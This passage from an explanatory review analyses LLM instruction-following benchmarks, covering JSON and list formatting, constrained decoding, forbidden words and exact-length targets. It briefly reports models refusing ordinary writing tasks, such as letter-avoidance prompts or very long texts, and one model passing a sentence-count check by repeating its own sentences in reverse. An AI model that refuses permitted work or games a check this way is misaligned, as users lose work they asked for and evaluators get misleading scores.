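| Without DeepSeek-R1 8B | 64% | 1% | 35% |

Dropping the dash rule removes more than half of the interaction in absolute terms, but particular pairings of model and constraint still account for a quarter of the remaining variation. In every version of the analysis, the constraint predicts the chance of success far better than the model does, and the interaction accounts for at least ten times as much variation as the model.

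The model's 2% share depends partly on which models were tested. These seven have similar averages, from 86% to 93%, and including some much weaker models would increase the share. A small share for the model is also common in other tests. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzes the scores that model judges gave to open-ended answers. The system being tested accounts for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation in scores on two well-known benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Those percentages describe individual scores and MOSAIC's describe averages over thousands of responses, so they aren't directly comparable.

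Large interactions are also common. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) tested reasoning and found that most of the explained variation came from item difficulty and from interactions of systems with benchmarks and with individual items. So MOSAIC's 35% counts against the strong form of the one-capability idea, but it doesn't show that instruction-following is less unified than reasoning.

Anand also warns that a test run only once can't separate interaction from noise. MOSAIC gives one rate per model and constraint, so the warning applies, but the noise can be estimated from the number of responses behind each rate. Each rate r should have a chance variance of about r(1 − r)/2,000. Summed over all the rates, this variance is roughly 0.4% of the interaction. The true figure may be several times higher if responses about the same product tend to fail together, but even then noise can't explain the pattern.

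But more prompts wouldn't remove any bias in the judging. One model, GPT-4o-mini, judges nine of the 21 constraints, and Anand shows that if a judge is biased towards some models, that bias stays the same size however many responses it scores.

The 35% also depends on measuring compliance in percentage points. In 1978 the psychologist Geoff Loftus pointed out that some interactions disappear when the scale changes, and *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) shows how overlooking this can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about forgetting and aging. Claude's lead over DeepSeek-R1, for example, is 18 percentage points on the Flesch target and less than 3 on JSON. But the lead is larger on JSON when failure rates are compared as ratios, because DeepSeek-R1 misses the Flesch target about 1.5 times as often as Claude and breaks the JSON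 rule about 25 times as often, or roughly 55 times in 2,000 against 2.

Loftus's point applies only when the same model leads on both constraints. When a different model leads on each, as with Claude and Llama on keywords and lists, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can remove the interaction. The reversals are therefore stronger evidence than the 35%.

### Rules in a crowd

Each compliance rate combines results from prompts with different numbers of constraints. Prompts with many constraints supply most of the observations, because a prompt adds one observation for each constraint it contains. Of the 2,000 observations behind each rate, about three quarters come from prompts with more than ten constraints, and only about ten test the constraint on its own. The average observation comes from a prompt with almost 14 constraints.

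That doesn't bias the comparison between models, because they all got the same prompts, but it does change what the rates mean. If a bank wants only dashed lists and a formal tone, Qwen3 might follow both much more often than its 34% on lists suggests, but ten prompts are too few to tell. Purpura and colleagues also find that compliance depends on a constraint's position in the list and on which other constraints come with it.

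Some of the constraints conflict. The code that checks for two or three paragraphs splits the text at every new line, so it counts each list item as a paragraph, and an email with six bullet points breaks the rule. The three models that almost always keep the body to two or three paragraphs, Qwen3, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, are also the three worst at dashed lists. The Llama models are much better at lists but worse at meeting the paragraph limit.

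Perhaps the models could all follow either rule alone, and they differ in which one they give up when the two conflict. But the paper reports that responses from Qwen3 and Gemini that do well on one of these rules tend to do well on the other, which a simple trade-off would not produce. If priorities do explain some of the interaction, a company could remove the conflict from its prompt instead of looking for another model.

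Claude scores 99.9% on the JSON rule and 100% on the start-marker rule, which is puzzling because a response that begins with a marker isn't valid JSON. Given the way MOSAIC draws its lists of constraints, about 63% of prompts that ask for JSON should also ask for the marker. If the checkers tested the raw output strictly, every response to those prompts would fail at least one of the two rules, and a model's two rates couldn't average more than about 68%.

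The checkers must be less strict than that. They may look for the marker inside the JSON field, where it doesn't break the JSON, or they may accept slightly broken JSON. A developer whose software reads the output would need to know which.

### Half a rule counts as a whole one

Most of MOSAIC's checkers give a score between 0 and 1, and Purpura and colleagues count anything from 0.5 up as full compliance. For several constraints this is generous:

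- A response meets the 25-word limit on sentences if half of its sentences do.
- It meets a request for two keywords if it includes one.
- It avoids two forbidden keywords if it avoids one.
- If JSON doesn't parse, the checker still gives partial credit, and more of it for minor errors.

The model judge is lenient in the same way. Its instructions describe 5 out of 10 as "neutral", and a 5 becomes 0.5, which passes. Of the eight constraints that every model meets more than 97% of the time, the judge scores six, including having a clear purpose and using positive language. Marketing copy tends to have both anyway, so default compliance may explain much of these high rates. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, but that doesn't rule out default compliance.

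High rates are therefore less impressive than they look, and low rates can be worse than they look. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81% on forbidden keywords, so in about a fifth of its responses it used more than half of the words it was told to avoid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7% on lists, so in 93% of its responses the checker found a dash at the start of fewer than half the lines.

A cutoff can also exaggerate a small difference in behaviour. An email with a greeting, an opening sentence, a closing sentence and a signature, each on its own line, fails if it has three dashed items, because only three of its seven lines begin with a dash. With five items, five of nine lines do, and it passes. Two models that both use dashes correctly could therefore have very different compliance rates if one writes longer lists. Some of the gap on dashed lists could come from this, or from how the checker reads text inside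 JSON. Averaging the scores before the cutoff is applied would show how much of the gap the cutoff causes.

### Old models and new ones

Compression may have lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the two models that did worst on lists. Purpura and colleagues ran both in a format called Q4_K_M, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. They mention no compression for the other five models.

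This kind of compression probably didn't cause the failures. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B in the same format and found an average IFEval score of 79.06%, against 78.93% for the original. But Kurt reports only the average, which could hide a drop on a single rule. Gemini provides better evidence, because it followed the dash rule only 42% of the time although Google served it through its own interface.

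These two models may also be closely related. The researchers ran them with Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer, and Ollama lists its standard 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 as built on Qwen3. Ollama used the same label for a model built on Llama until DeepSeek released an update, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* doesn't say which version it tested, but in November 2025 the label probably referred to the one built on Qwen3.

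If so, the seven models are less independent than they seem, and their failures on lists may partly share a cause. But the two models still differ widely on some constraints. Qwen3 leads by 26 points on the Flesch target, while DeepSeek-R1 leads by 25 on keeping paragraphs short. DeepSeek made its version by training the Qwen model on reasoning from a larger model, and that extra training may have been enough to change which rules the model follows.

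All seven models have since been superseded, so their individual rates are of little use for choosing a model now. However, the benchmark *LIFT* (October 2026) finds that newer models with similar averages still fail on different types of constraint. Mid-tier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 fall behind mainly on lists and tables. GPT-5 nano, a small model, trails the strongest ones on every type, as we would expect if models differed in a general ability to follow instructions. That ability seems to separate weak models from strong ones fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of which rules a strong model will break.

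## Formatting and output structure

All seven models in MOSAIC follow the JSON rule at least 97% of the time, while compliance with the rule about dashes ranges from 7% to 99%. Code can check both rules, but they may differ in how many separate choices a model has to get right.

### One choice or many

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text written so far. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

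An early token can therefore largely determine whether a reply follows the required format. A reply that starts with "Here's" can no longer be valid JSON. If it starts with a curly bracket, the most likely continuation is the rest of a JSON object. MOSAIC's JSON has a single field, so the model then only has to encode quotation marks and line breaks properly and close the object.

The first bullet in a list probably has a similar effect, since a model that starts with an asterisk tends to continue the pattern. But at every new line the model chooses between another list item, a heading and an ordinary sentence. If it chose correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, only 67% of 20-line emails would have none.

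This account is mostly inference. A direct test would force the first bullet to be a dash and measure what happens to the rest of the list. Some existing results fit the account. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) asked six open-weight models to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed layout. The models produced a valid layout 65% of the time in JSON but 47% in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings and lists. The Markdown layout allowed two headings and no other line starting with two hash signs, so a model could break it at any new line by adding a heading out of habit.

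In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to return only JSON. The most common failure was adding a code fence, the three backticks that mark a block of code in Markdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 began all 475 of its first attempts with a fence, so every one failed. Claude Opus 4.8 used no fences in 265 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used none in 502, but the newer Sonnet 5 used one in 13% of its attempts.

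A JSON score also depends a lot on the checker. When Verma removed the code fences from Haiku's failed replies, 45% of them met every requirement. MOSAIC's more lenient checker might have passed many of them with the fences in place.

Valid JSON can still break rules about what goes in each field. One of Verma's rules required identifiers to start with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name is a street address. GPT-4o most often failed by returning the schema, which describes the required fields, instead of filling it in.

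### Why the dash rule fails

Models often write in Markdown, where asterisks and numbers are normal list markers, so some may just be using their usual style. MOSAIC can't test this explanation because it doesn't measure default compliance.

The dash rule may also conflict with other rules in the prompt. Purpura and colleagues report that following it correlates negatively with following the JSON rule for Qwen3 (−0.25) but positively for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.22), which would suggest a conflict in only one of the models. But it isn't clear what these correlations measure. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.74 for Gemini between the dash rule and the start-marker rule, which Gemini followed 100% of the time. A result that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the correlations can't come from the same verdicts as the compliance rates. This also weakens the evidence against a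 trade-off between the dash rule and the paragraph limit, which rests on the same correlations.

The checker may cause some of the failures, because a list inside valid JSON may reach it as a single line. Probably about 63% of the prompts with the dash rule also ask for JSON. If the checker reads the raw output, a model that writes correct JSON can pass the dash rule at most about 37% of the time. Qwen3 scores 34% and Gemini 42%. These two models also do worst at keeping paragraphs short, a rule that an email written on a single line would often break.

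The Llama models could then have scored 97% and 99% only by putting real line breaks inside the JSON. A strict parser rejects that, but MOSAIC's checker might treat it as a minor error and pass it. The Llamas' high scores on lists would then be partly due to writing invalid JSON.

Qwen3 and Gemini almost always satisfy the rule requiring two or three paragraphs. This counts against the explanation, because a one-line email has only one paragraph and could pass only if that earned enough partial credit. A good way to test it would be to compare dash compliance in prompts with and without the JSON rule. DeepSeek-R1's results need another explanation in any case, because even if all its passes came from prompts without the JSON rule, it would have followed the dash rule in only about a fifth of those prompts.

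### Instructions that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of trained habits more directly. It used 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, to ask models to do the opposite of what their training usually rewards. Model judges scored the replies. The table shows English scores for OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, and for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

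| Instruction type | What it asks for | o3-high | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Include a set number of typos | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write working code with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
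| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | Avoid a stock solution to a familiar-looking problem | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow an instruction that changes partway through | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
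| **Overall** | | **75.7** | **54.2** | **40.3** |

Across all 22 models, scores for counter-conventional formatting range from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. There are only 41 such prompts in English, so each score has a standard error of up to 8 points.

The paper attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia", meaning that models trained on human annotators' tidy, structured example answers keep producing the same structure when a user asks for something else. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the training data, so they haven't shown that it is the cause. Their prompts ask models to avoid lists, while those in MOSAIC ask for lists with a particular bullet.

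The results for code are hard to explain by habit alone. Writing comments is also a trained habit, and a model has to resist it on every line, yet the median score for code without comments is 80%. Perhaps users ask for uncommented code fairly often, so training covers it.

Reasoning before answering seems to help with formatting. Qwen3-235B scores 58% with reasoning and 22% without, possibly because the model can choose a format before it writes the first visible token. But the reasoning version does much worse at question correction, so reasoning doesn't improve every kind of instruction-following.

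### Style rules in code

Rules about code style are easy to score because programmers have long used programs called linters to check them. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 rules, most of them from a popular Python linter, into a set called VeriCode. The set has nine rules on style, nine on logic, six on documentation, four on error handling and two on the use of software libraries. One rule limits every line to a set length, such as 79 characters. Others limit the number of branches in a function or require a particular layout for the notes that describe it.

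The researchers added five of these rules to each of about 2,200 programming problems and tested 31 models. On everyday programming tasks, seven leading models followed a single rule 82% to 89% of the time. With five rules in one prompt, the best model, Claude 4 Opus, followed all five 47% of the time.

These rates would be higher for typical style rules, because Zhong and colleagues removed any rule that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of working code. This filtering may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the seven models on everyday tasks.

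The rules concern style, but they also affected whether the code worked. With five rules in one prompt, o4 mini solved almost 10% fewer everyday tasks than it did without them, while Claude 4 Opus solved 2% more. Kimi K2 solved 16% fewer contest problems. Introducing the rules one at a time over a conversation generally improved compliance, but it also broke more code on everyday tasks.

### Valid structure, wrong values

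Most companies that ask for JSON want to extract data from documents, so they need correct values as well as a valid file. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the output with a verified answer. The texts were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents converted to text, and meeting transcripts.

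| Model and source | Output fits the schema | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Wikipedia | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7, Wikipedia | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, Wikipedia | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, scanned documents | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, meetings | 86.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, meetings | 99.1% | 19.7% |

GPT-5.4's answers to the Wikipedia questions almost always fit the schema, but only 49% of them had every value right. In one of the meetings, participants gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", an error no schema check would catch.

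The scoring is strict, so some values marked wrong are harmless. "United States" gets no credit where the answer is "American", and correct items in a different order count as wrong. Singh and colleagues also work for a company that sells one of the models tested, though that model didn't come first. Even so, the gap between schema compliance and value accuracy is too large to come from wording alone, and the models that fit the schema most often aren't the ones with the most accurate values.

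*LLMStructBench* (2026), another test of data extraction, also separates missing fields from incorrect values. Singh and colleagues note its finding that prompting strategy mattered more than model size. They also cite *DeepJSONEval*, which found that performance drops significantly when JSON objects are nested more deeply.

### Constrained decoding

Developers don't have to rely on the model to get the format right. With constrained decoding, software blocks any token that would break it:

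1. The software converts the required format into a grammar, which defines the tokens that may come next at any point.
2. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, updates its place in the grammar and returns to step 2.

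Suppose the model writing the bank's email gives "Here's" a 60% chance of being the first token and a curly bracket 30%. The grammar allows only the bracket, so Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, is 0.3. Dividing the bracket's probability by Z raises it to 100%, so the greeting that broke the bank's software can't appear before the JSON.

Besides enforcing brackets, a grammar could require every line of a list to start with a dash, or an answer to have exactly four letters. But it can't keep the tone formal or stop the model from advertising the wrong interest rate. Verma points out that a JSON schema also can't express some checks between fields, such as whether a stated total matches the number of items.

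Even with constrained decoding, the format is sometimes invalid. In Lee and colleagues' tests, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%. Some of the remaining failures may be replies cut off at the length limit, which a grammar can't prevent. Singh and colleagues tried schema enforcement with three models on 115 meeting transcripts. It raised the share of valid outputs from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than about 3 points.

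Blocking tokens one at a time can also push a model into an answer it would rarely give otherwise. Suppose the bank's software must label a customer's message either "credit card" or "savings", and the message is about savings at a credit union. Without this constraint, the model would start with "credit" 90% of the time, nearly always to write "credit union", and would answer "savings" the other 10%. The grammar allows "credit" as the first word but only "card" after it, so the label is "credit card" 90% of the time. If the software instead let the model write freely and retried until it got a permitted label, the label would be "savings" about 92% of the time.

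### Do strict formats make reasoning worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a structured format. More recent work suggests that most, but not all, of the loss comes from something other than constrained decoding, which many researchers had blamed.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They gave models questions in mathematics, science and logic with no format, with a requested format, and with the same request plus a grammar that enforced it. The six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy with no format, 57.3% with the request and 55.7% with the grammar added, so most of the loss came from the request. Structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot.

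Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing on average when asked for a format, which suggests training can remove the problem.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement doesn't hurt at all if the prompt and expected format stay the same. They give a proof for the case where the model has finished reasoning and only the final answer is constrained. If the grammar permits the correct answer, then

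probability with the grammar = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step on the way to the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. This holds even in the credit union example, where "savings" stays at 10%. But the proof compares the grammar with a single free attempt, and retrying would have done much better. It also doesn't cover a grammar that constrains the reasoning itself, where the authors accept that the effect could go either way.

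In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when the prompt and format were the same. Their results disagree with those of Lee and colleagues partly because the two groups score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it from the output, so a grammar that repairs the format improves the score. Lee and colleagues look for the answer even in broken output, so the same repair doesn't raise the score.

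The strongest case against strict formats concerns small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that these models need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema forces the steps into fields designed for software. The result can be a "wrong answer, valid schema". Lee and colleagues' results for mathematics in JSON support this. Their smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, lost 12 points when asked for JSON and 23 when a grammar enforced it. Enforcement also lowered the scores of two larger Qwen3 models by about 6 more points each, so the grammar's effect is small on average but large for some models.

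A grammar can also hurt a model that does well when simply asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell 3 points when it was asked for XML, another structured format, but 59 points when a grammar enforced it. With the grammar, it sometimes wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. It didn't have this problem with JSON, perhaps because OpenAI trained it mainly on that format.

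Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a second step avoids most of the loss in accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in only 2. The method takes two calls to the model and roughly twice as many tokens.

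## Words to include, words to avoid, and lengths to hit

Suppose the bank wants its email to include the word "growth", avoid the word "guaranteed" and run to exactly 200 words. Code can check all three rules by searching or counting, so benchmarks often average scores on such rules under a heading like "lexical" or "length". But the rules are difficult in different ways for a model that writes one token at a time.

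### One success, no slips, or a running total

Consider a 200-word email that must include "growth" and avoid "guaranteed". The model has to write "growth" only once, so if it had a 1% chance of doing so at each position, it would include the word 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87). But it has to avoid "guaranteed" at every position, so with just a 0.5% chance of a slip at each one, it would succeed only 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37). Real chances vary from word to word, but the difference remains, because the model can add a missing "growth" as late as the last line while it can't remove a "guaranteed" it has already written.

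A length rule applies to the whole text rather than to any single word. Whether an email should end after a particular sentence depends on how many words the model has already written, so it needs a running count, or some substitute for one, and has to finish the email at the required length.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested all three demands with a benchmark called the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, or CSE. It has about 4,500 prompts, each with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that code can check without a model judge. The table gives compliance rates, averaged over 15 models, for some of these constraints when each was the only one in the prompt.

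| Constraint, asked alone | Demand | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Include all the listed words | Inclusion | 98% |
| Avoid one word | Avoidance | 98% |
| Use no digits | Avoidance | 99% |
| Avoid one letter | Avoidance | 47% |
| Never use the same word twice | Avoidance | 47% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | Counting | 100% |
| Make the word count divisible by a given number | Counting | 24% |
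| Include a sentence that correctly states the text's own word count | Counting | 22% |

The type of demand doesn't determine how hard a rule is to follow. Avoiding one word is as easy as including several, probably because the rule so rarely affects what the model would write. An essay on renewable energy may never need a particular forbidden word. But CSE's banned letters rank between fifth and fifteenth in frequency in English, so most ordinary sentences would contain them. The difficulty of counting also depends on how many items the model has to track, which is a handful for an exact number of sentences and dozens for an exact number of words.

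Some of the low rates may be mostly luck. If the divisor were four, a writer who ignored the divisibility rule would still satisfy it 25% of the time. A model could also pass the rule about stating the word count by ignoring the request for an essay and writing only "This text contains exactly 6 words", which is six words long.

Models also differ widely around these averages. When given one constraint at a time, GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of them and Kimi K2.6 met 48.4%. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 failed the letter rule 58 times, but 50 of those failures were refusals whose explanation contained the letter, and only eight were in the requested text itself. Avoiding a letter is still hard for most of the 15 models, though not for GPT-5.5, the best of them.

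### Letters inside tokens

Tokenization, the division of text into tokens, may explain why constraints on letters are harder to follow than constraints on words. Each token reaches the model as a number. If "security" is a single token, nothing in its number shows that the word contains a "u", so the model has to learn the spelling from its training text. To obey a ban on "u", it has to avoid thousands of tokens based on the spellings it has learned.

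Words are also hard to count because the number of tokens, and therefore steps, in two hundred words varies. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual name may take four, and punctuation marks often take one each.

The high rate for avoiding digits fits this account, because digits usually have their own tokens and a ban on them covers only a few tokens. But most essays also don't need digits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

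The position of the first mistake suggests that models also fail because in some replies they never really apply the rule, rather than lapsing occasionally. A model that slipped at a steady rate and still passed 30% of the time would typically make its first slip about a third of the way through a failed reply. The three Llama models in CSE typically broke the letter rule after only 10% to 13% of the text.

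Some failures of the letter rule aren't spelling mistakes. Vasileva classified 5,267 failures of the rule, from prompts with any number of constraints. In 989, the model refused and used the letter in its explanation, and in 210 it used the letter while restating the rule. About three quarters were genuine mistakes.

The scoring also makes avoidance look harder than inclusion. CSE's checkers score only the text between two answer tags, but if the tags are missing they score the whole reply, which may include the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags properly in only 47% of its replies and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Extra text can break a letter ban or repeat a word, but it can't remove a required word. Part of the gap between inclusion and avoidance (98% versus 47%) may therefore come from stray reasoning.

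CSE also includes prompts that no reply can satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Models usually included the word and broke the ban. But when a prompt asked for certain numbers and banned digits, they usually left out the numbers. In both cases they kept the rule that is easier to follow on its own, rather than generally putting inclusion ahead of avoidance.

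### Nearly right

CSE gives each reply a partial score as well as a pass or fail. A 48-word reply scores 0.96 when the target is 50 words, but it still fails. The partial-credit gap is the average partial score minus the compliance rate. These figures cover prompts with one to twelve constraints, so the compliance rates are mostly lower than those for constraints given alone.

The rule against repeating words has an average partial score of 78.6% and a compliance rate of 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. The gap is 49 points for avoiding a letter, 10 for avoiding a word, and 2 for including required words. Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that models understand a rule but can't keep following it throughout a reply.

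That reading needs a comparison with text written without the rule, because ordinary English would also earn a lot of partial credit. Most letters in any essay are not the banned one, and many words in a short text appear only once. On the impossible prompts, replies averaged a partial score of 98% on the letter rule, although only a third passed. Such a high score is weak evidence that a model understood the rule or even tried to follow it.

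For required words, partial scores are only slightly above the compliance rate. They would be well above it if models often included two words out of three. Failed replies seem to contain almost none of the words, which points to refusals or missing answers more than to accidental omissions.

One case does show a model interpreting a rule correctly but failing to carry it out. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words and corrected itself, but ended with counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs that should match are off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed with a worse piece of writing, because it repeated its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guaranteed matching counts.

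Whether partial credit is useful depends on the rule. If an email is supposed to be 200 words long, 198 is usually just as good. But if a bank's lawyers have banned the word "guaranteed", an email that uses it once has failed, even if every other word is fine.

### Does naming a forbidden word make it more likely?

An instruction to avoid a word has to name that word. The evidence suggests that naming it helps much more often than it hurts, though it sometimes makes the model more likely to use the word, as many users suspect.

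*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides the most direct test, using 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Rana first measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give that answer, and then added an instruction not to use the word. Rana calls the initial probability "semantic pressure". If the ban had no effect, the model would avoid a word with a pressure of 0.9 only 10% of the time.

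Violations rose with pressure. When the initial probability was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers, and when it was 0.8 or more, in 44%. Rana fits the trend with a curve, where P₀ is the initial probability:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The curve describes averages well but individual prompts poorly. It still helps explain why results for forbidden words vary so much between benchmarks. A ban on "guaranteed" is much harder to follow in an email about a savings account than in an essay about volcanoes.

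Rana tested whether the ban itself made the word more likely by comparing the word's probability with and without the instruction. The instruction raised the probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and in 13% of those where it didn't, or about one in six prompts overall. In another 40% of the failures, the instruction clearly lowered the probability, but not by enough, and in the remaining third it had little effect. Most failures therefore happened because the ban was too weak, not because it backfired.

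Rana also looked for the cause inside the network, which has 28 layers. Successes and failures looked alike until about the last six. In those layers, some components pushed towards the forbidden word and others against it, and in failures the push towards it was stronger. Replacing the activations in these layers with those from a run without the ban raised the word's probability in successes and lowered it in failures, so the layers carry the instruction's effect.

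Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. This popular explanation therefore can't account for why some prompts fail.

These prompts are an extreme case, because the forbidden word is the right answer and there may be no good one-word alternative. Someone writing an email can replace "guaranteed" with another word or leave the claim out.

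Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for backfiring in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models a topic and an instruction not to mention a word, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the word's probability. The word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. They compare this to how people tend to think of a white bear when told not to.

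But their main comparison is between a recent ban and a distant one, not between a ban and no ban. Mentioning a word tends to make a model more likely to repeat it, even when the sentence forbids it, and this effect could fade with distance. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were also not trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, showed little or no rebound.

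*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used the game Taboo to compare how two open models describe a word when they are told which words are forbidden and when they aren't. Each of the 194 Italian cards had a word to describe and five related words that the player couldn't use. A description failed if it used a forbidden word or another word with the same root.

| Model | Not told the forbidden words | Told to avoid them |
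|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | – | 97.4% |

The forbidden words on a Taboo card are the ones a player would most want to use. Naming them still raised compliance by 57 points for Gemma and 48 for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning. Naming a word may have backfired in some descriptions, but the overall benefit is very large.

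Candussio and colleagues also steered Gemma's activations away from the forbidden concepts without listing the words in the prompt. Compliance was 56%, better than with no intervention but far worse than with a list. Blocking the forbidden tokens, as in constrained decoding, raised Gemma's compliance to as much as 98.5%. For GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning, however, blocking did worse than asking the model to avoid the words. Almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the answer by using the word on the card itself.

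Rana suggests replacing "do not say Paris" with something like "do not mention any cities", so that the prompt never contains the forbidden word. That might prevent the failures where naming the word raised its probability, but none of these three studies tested the change. A broader ban would also forbid words that the user doesn't mind.

### Hitting an exact length

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests length rules over a much wider range than CSE. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, include questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. It combines each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of rule ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts. For Chinese, it counts characters instead of words.

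They measure each reply in two ways. Length deviation is the size of the miss as a share of the target:

LD = (actual length − target length) / target length

The length score turns this into a number from 0 to 100. For exact lengths, it is

LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the reply is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if the reply is too long

Replies under the target length lose more points than replies over it, because a user can cut extra text. With a target of 200 words, a 180-word reply scores 61 and a 220-word reply scores 82. A model could miss every target by a few words and still score above 90, so a length score is not a compliance rate.

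By this measure, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60 on exact lengths. A single reply scores 60 if it is about 10% too short or 26% too long. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.0. Scores fell as targets grew. o3-mini stayed above 80 for targets up to 128 words, but no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more.

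"At most" limits look far easier, with 19 of the 26 models scoring above 90. But a model can satisfy them by stopping early, without counting. The test includes limits as high as 8,192 words, and almost any ordinary reply is shorter than that, so much of the result must come from replies that would have met the limit anyway. "At least" limits also leave room for error, but a model can't meet them by stopping early, and only six models scored above 90.

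Combining the three kinds of rule in one "length" score would therefore mix exact lengths, which models lack the skill to hit, with "at most" limits, which take little skill to meet. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37 on exact lengths and 98 on "at most" limits.

### Misjudging the length

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models can't accurately track how much they have written, so they asked each one to add a word count to the end of its text. The models tended to overshoot short targets and undercount their words, and to undershoot long targets and overcount them. In both cases the reported count was closer to the target than the actual count was. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction, however much it had written.

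This shows that models can't report their word counts accurately, but not that this inability causes them to miss the target. A model might decide when to stop using some other internal signal that it can't put into a number. Some failures also have nothing to do with counting. When the target was 8,192 words, models refused, stopped early or otherwise avoided the work in more than 10% of replies on average.

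A 2026 study led by some of the same researchers tested the idea by teaching models to count. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four small open models on requests for texts of 10 to 4,000 words. The training rewarded each reply for how close it came to the target:

reward = max(0, 1 − |actual length − target length| / target length)

They also showed each model its own replies, asked how many words each contained, and trained it on the correct number. Across three length benchmarks, the models gained an average of 21 points, but the method beat the best reward-based alternative by only 4.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice at hitting targets, and less from learning to count.

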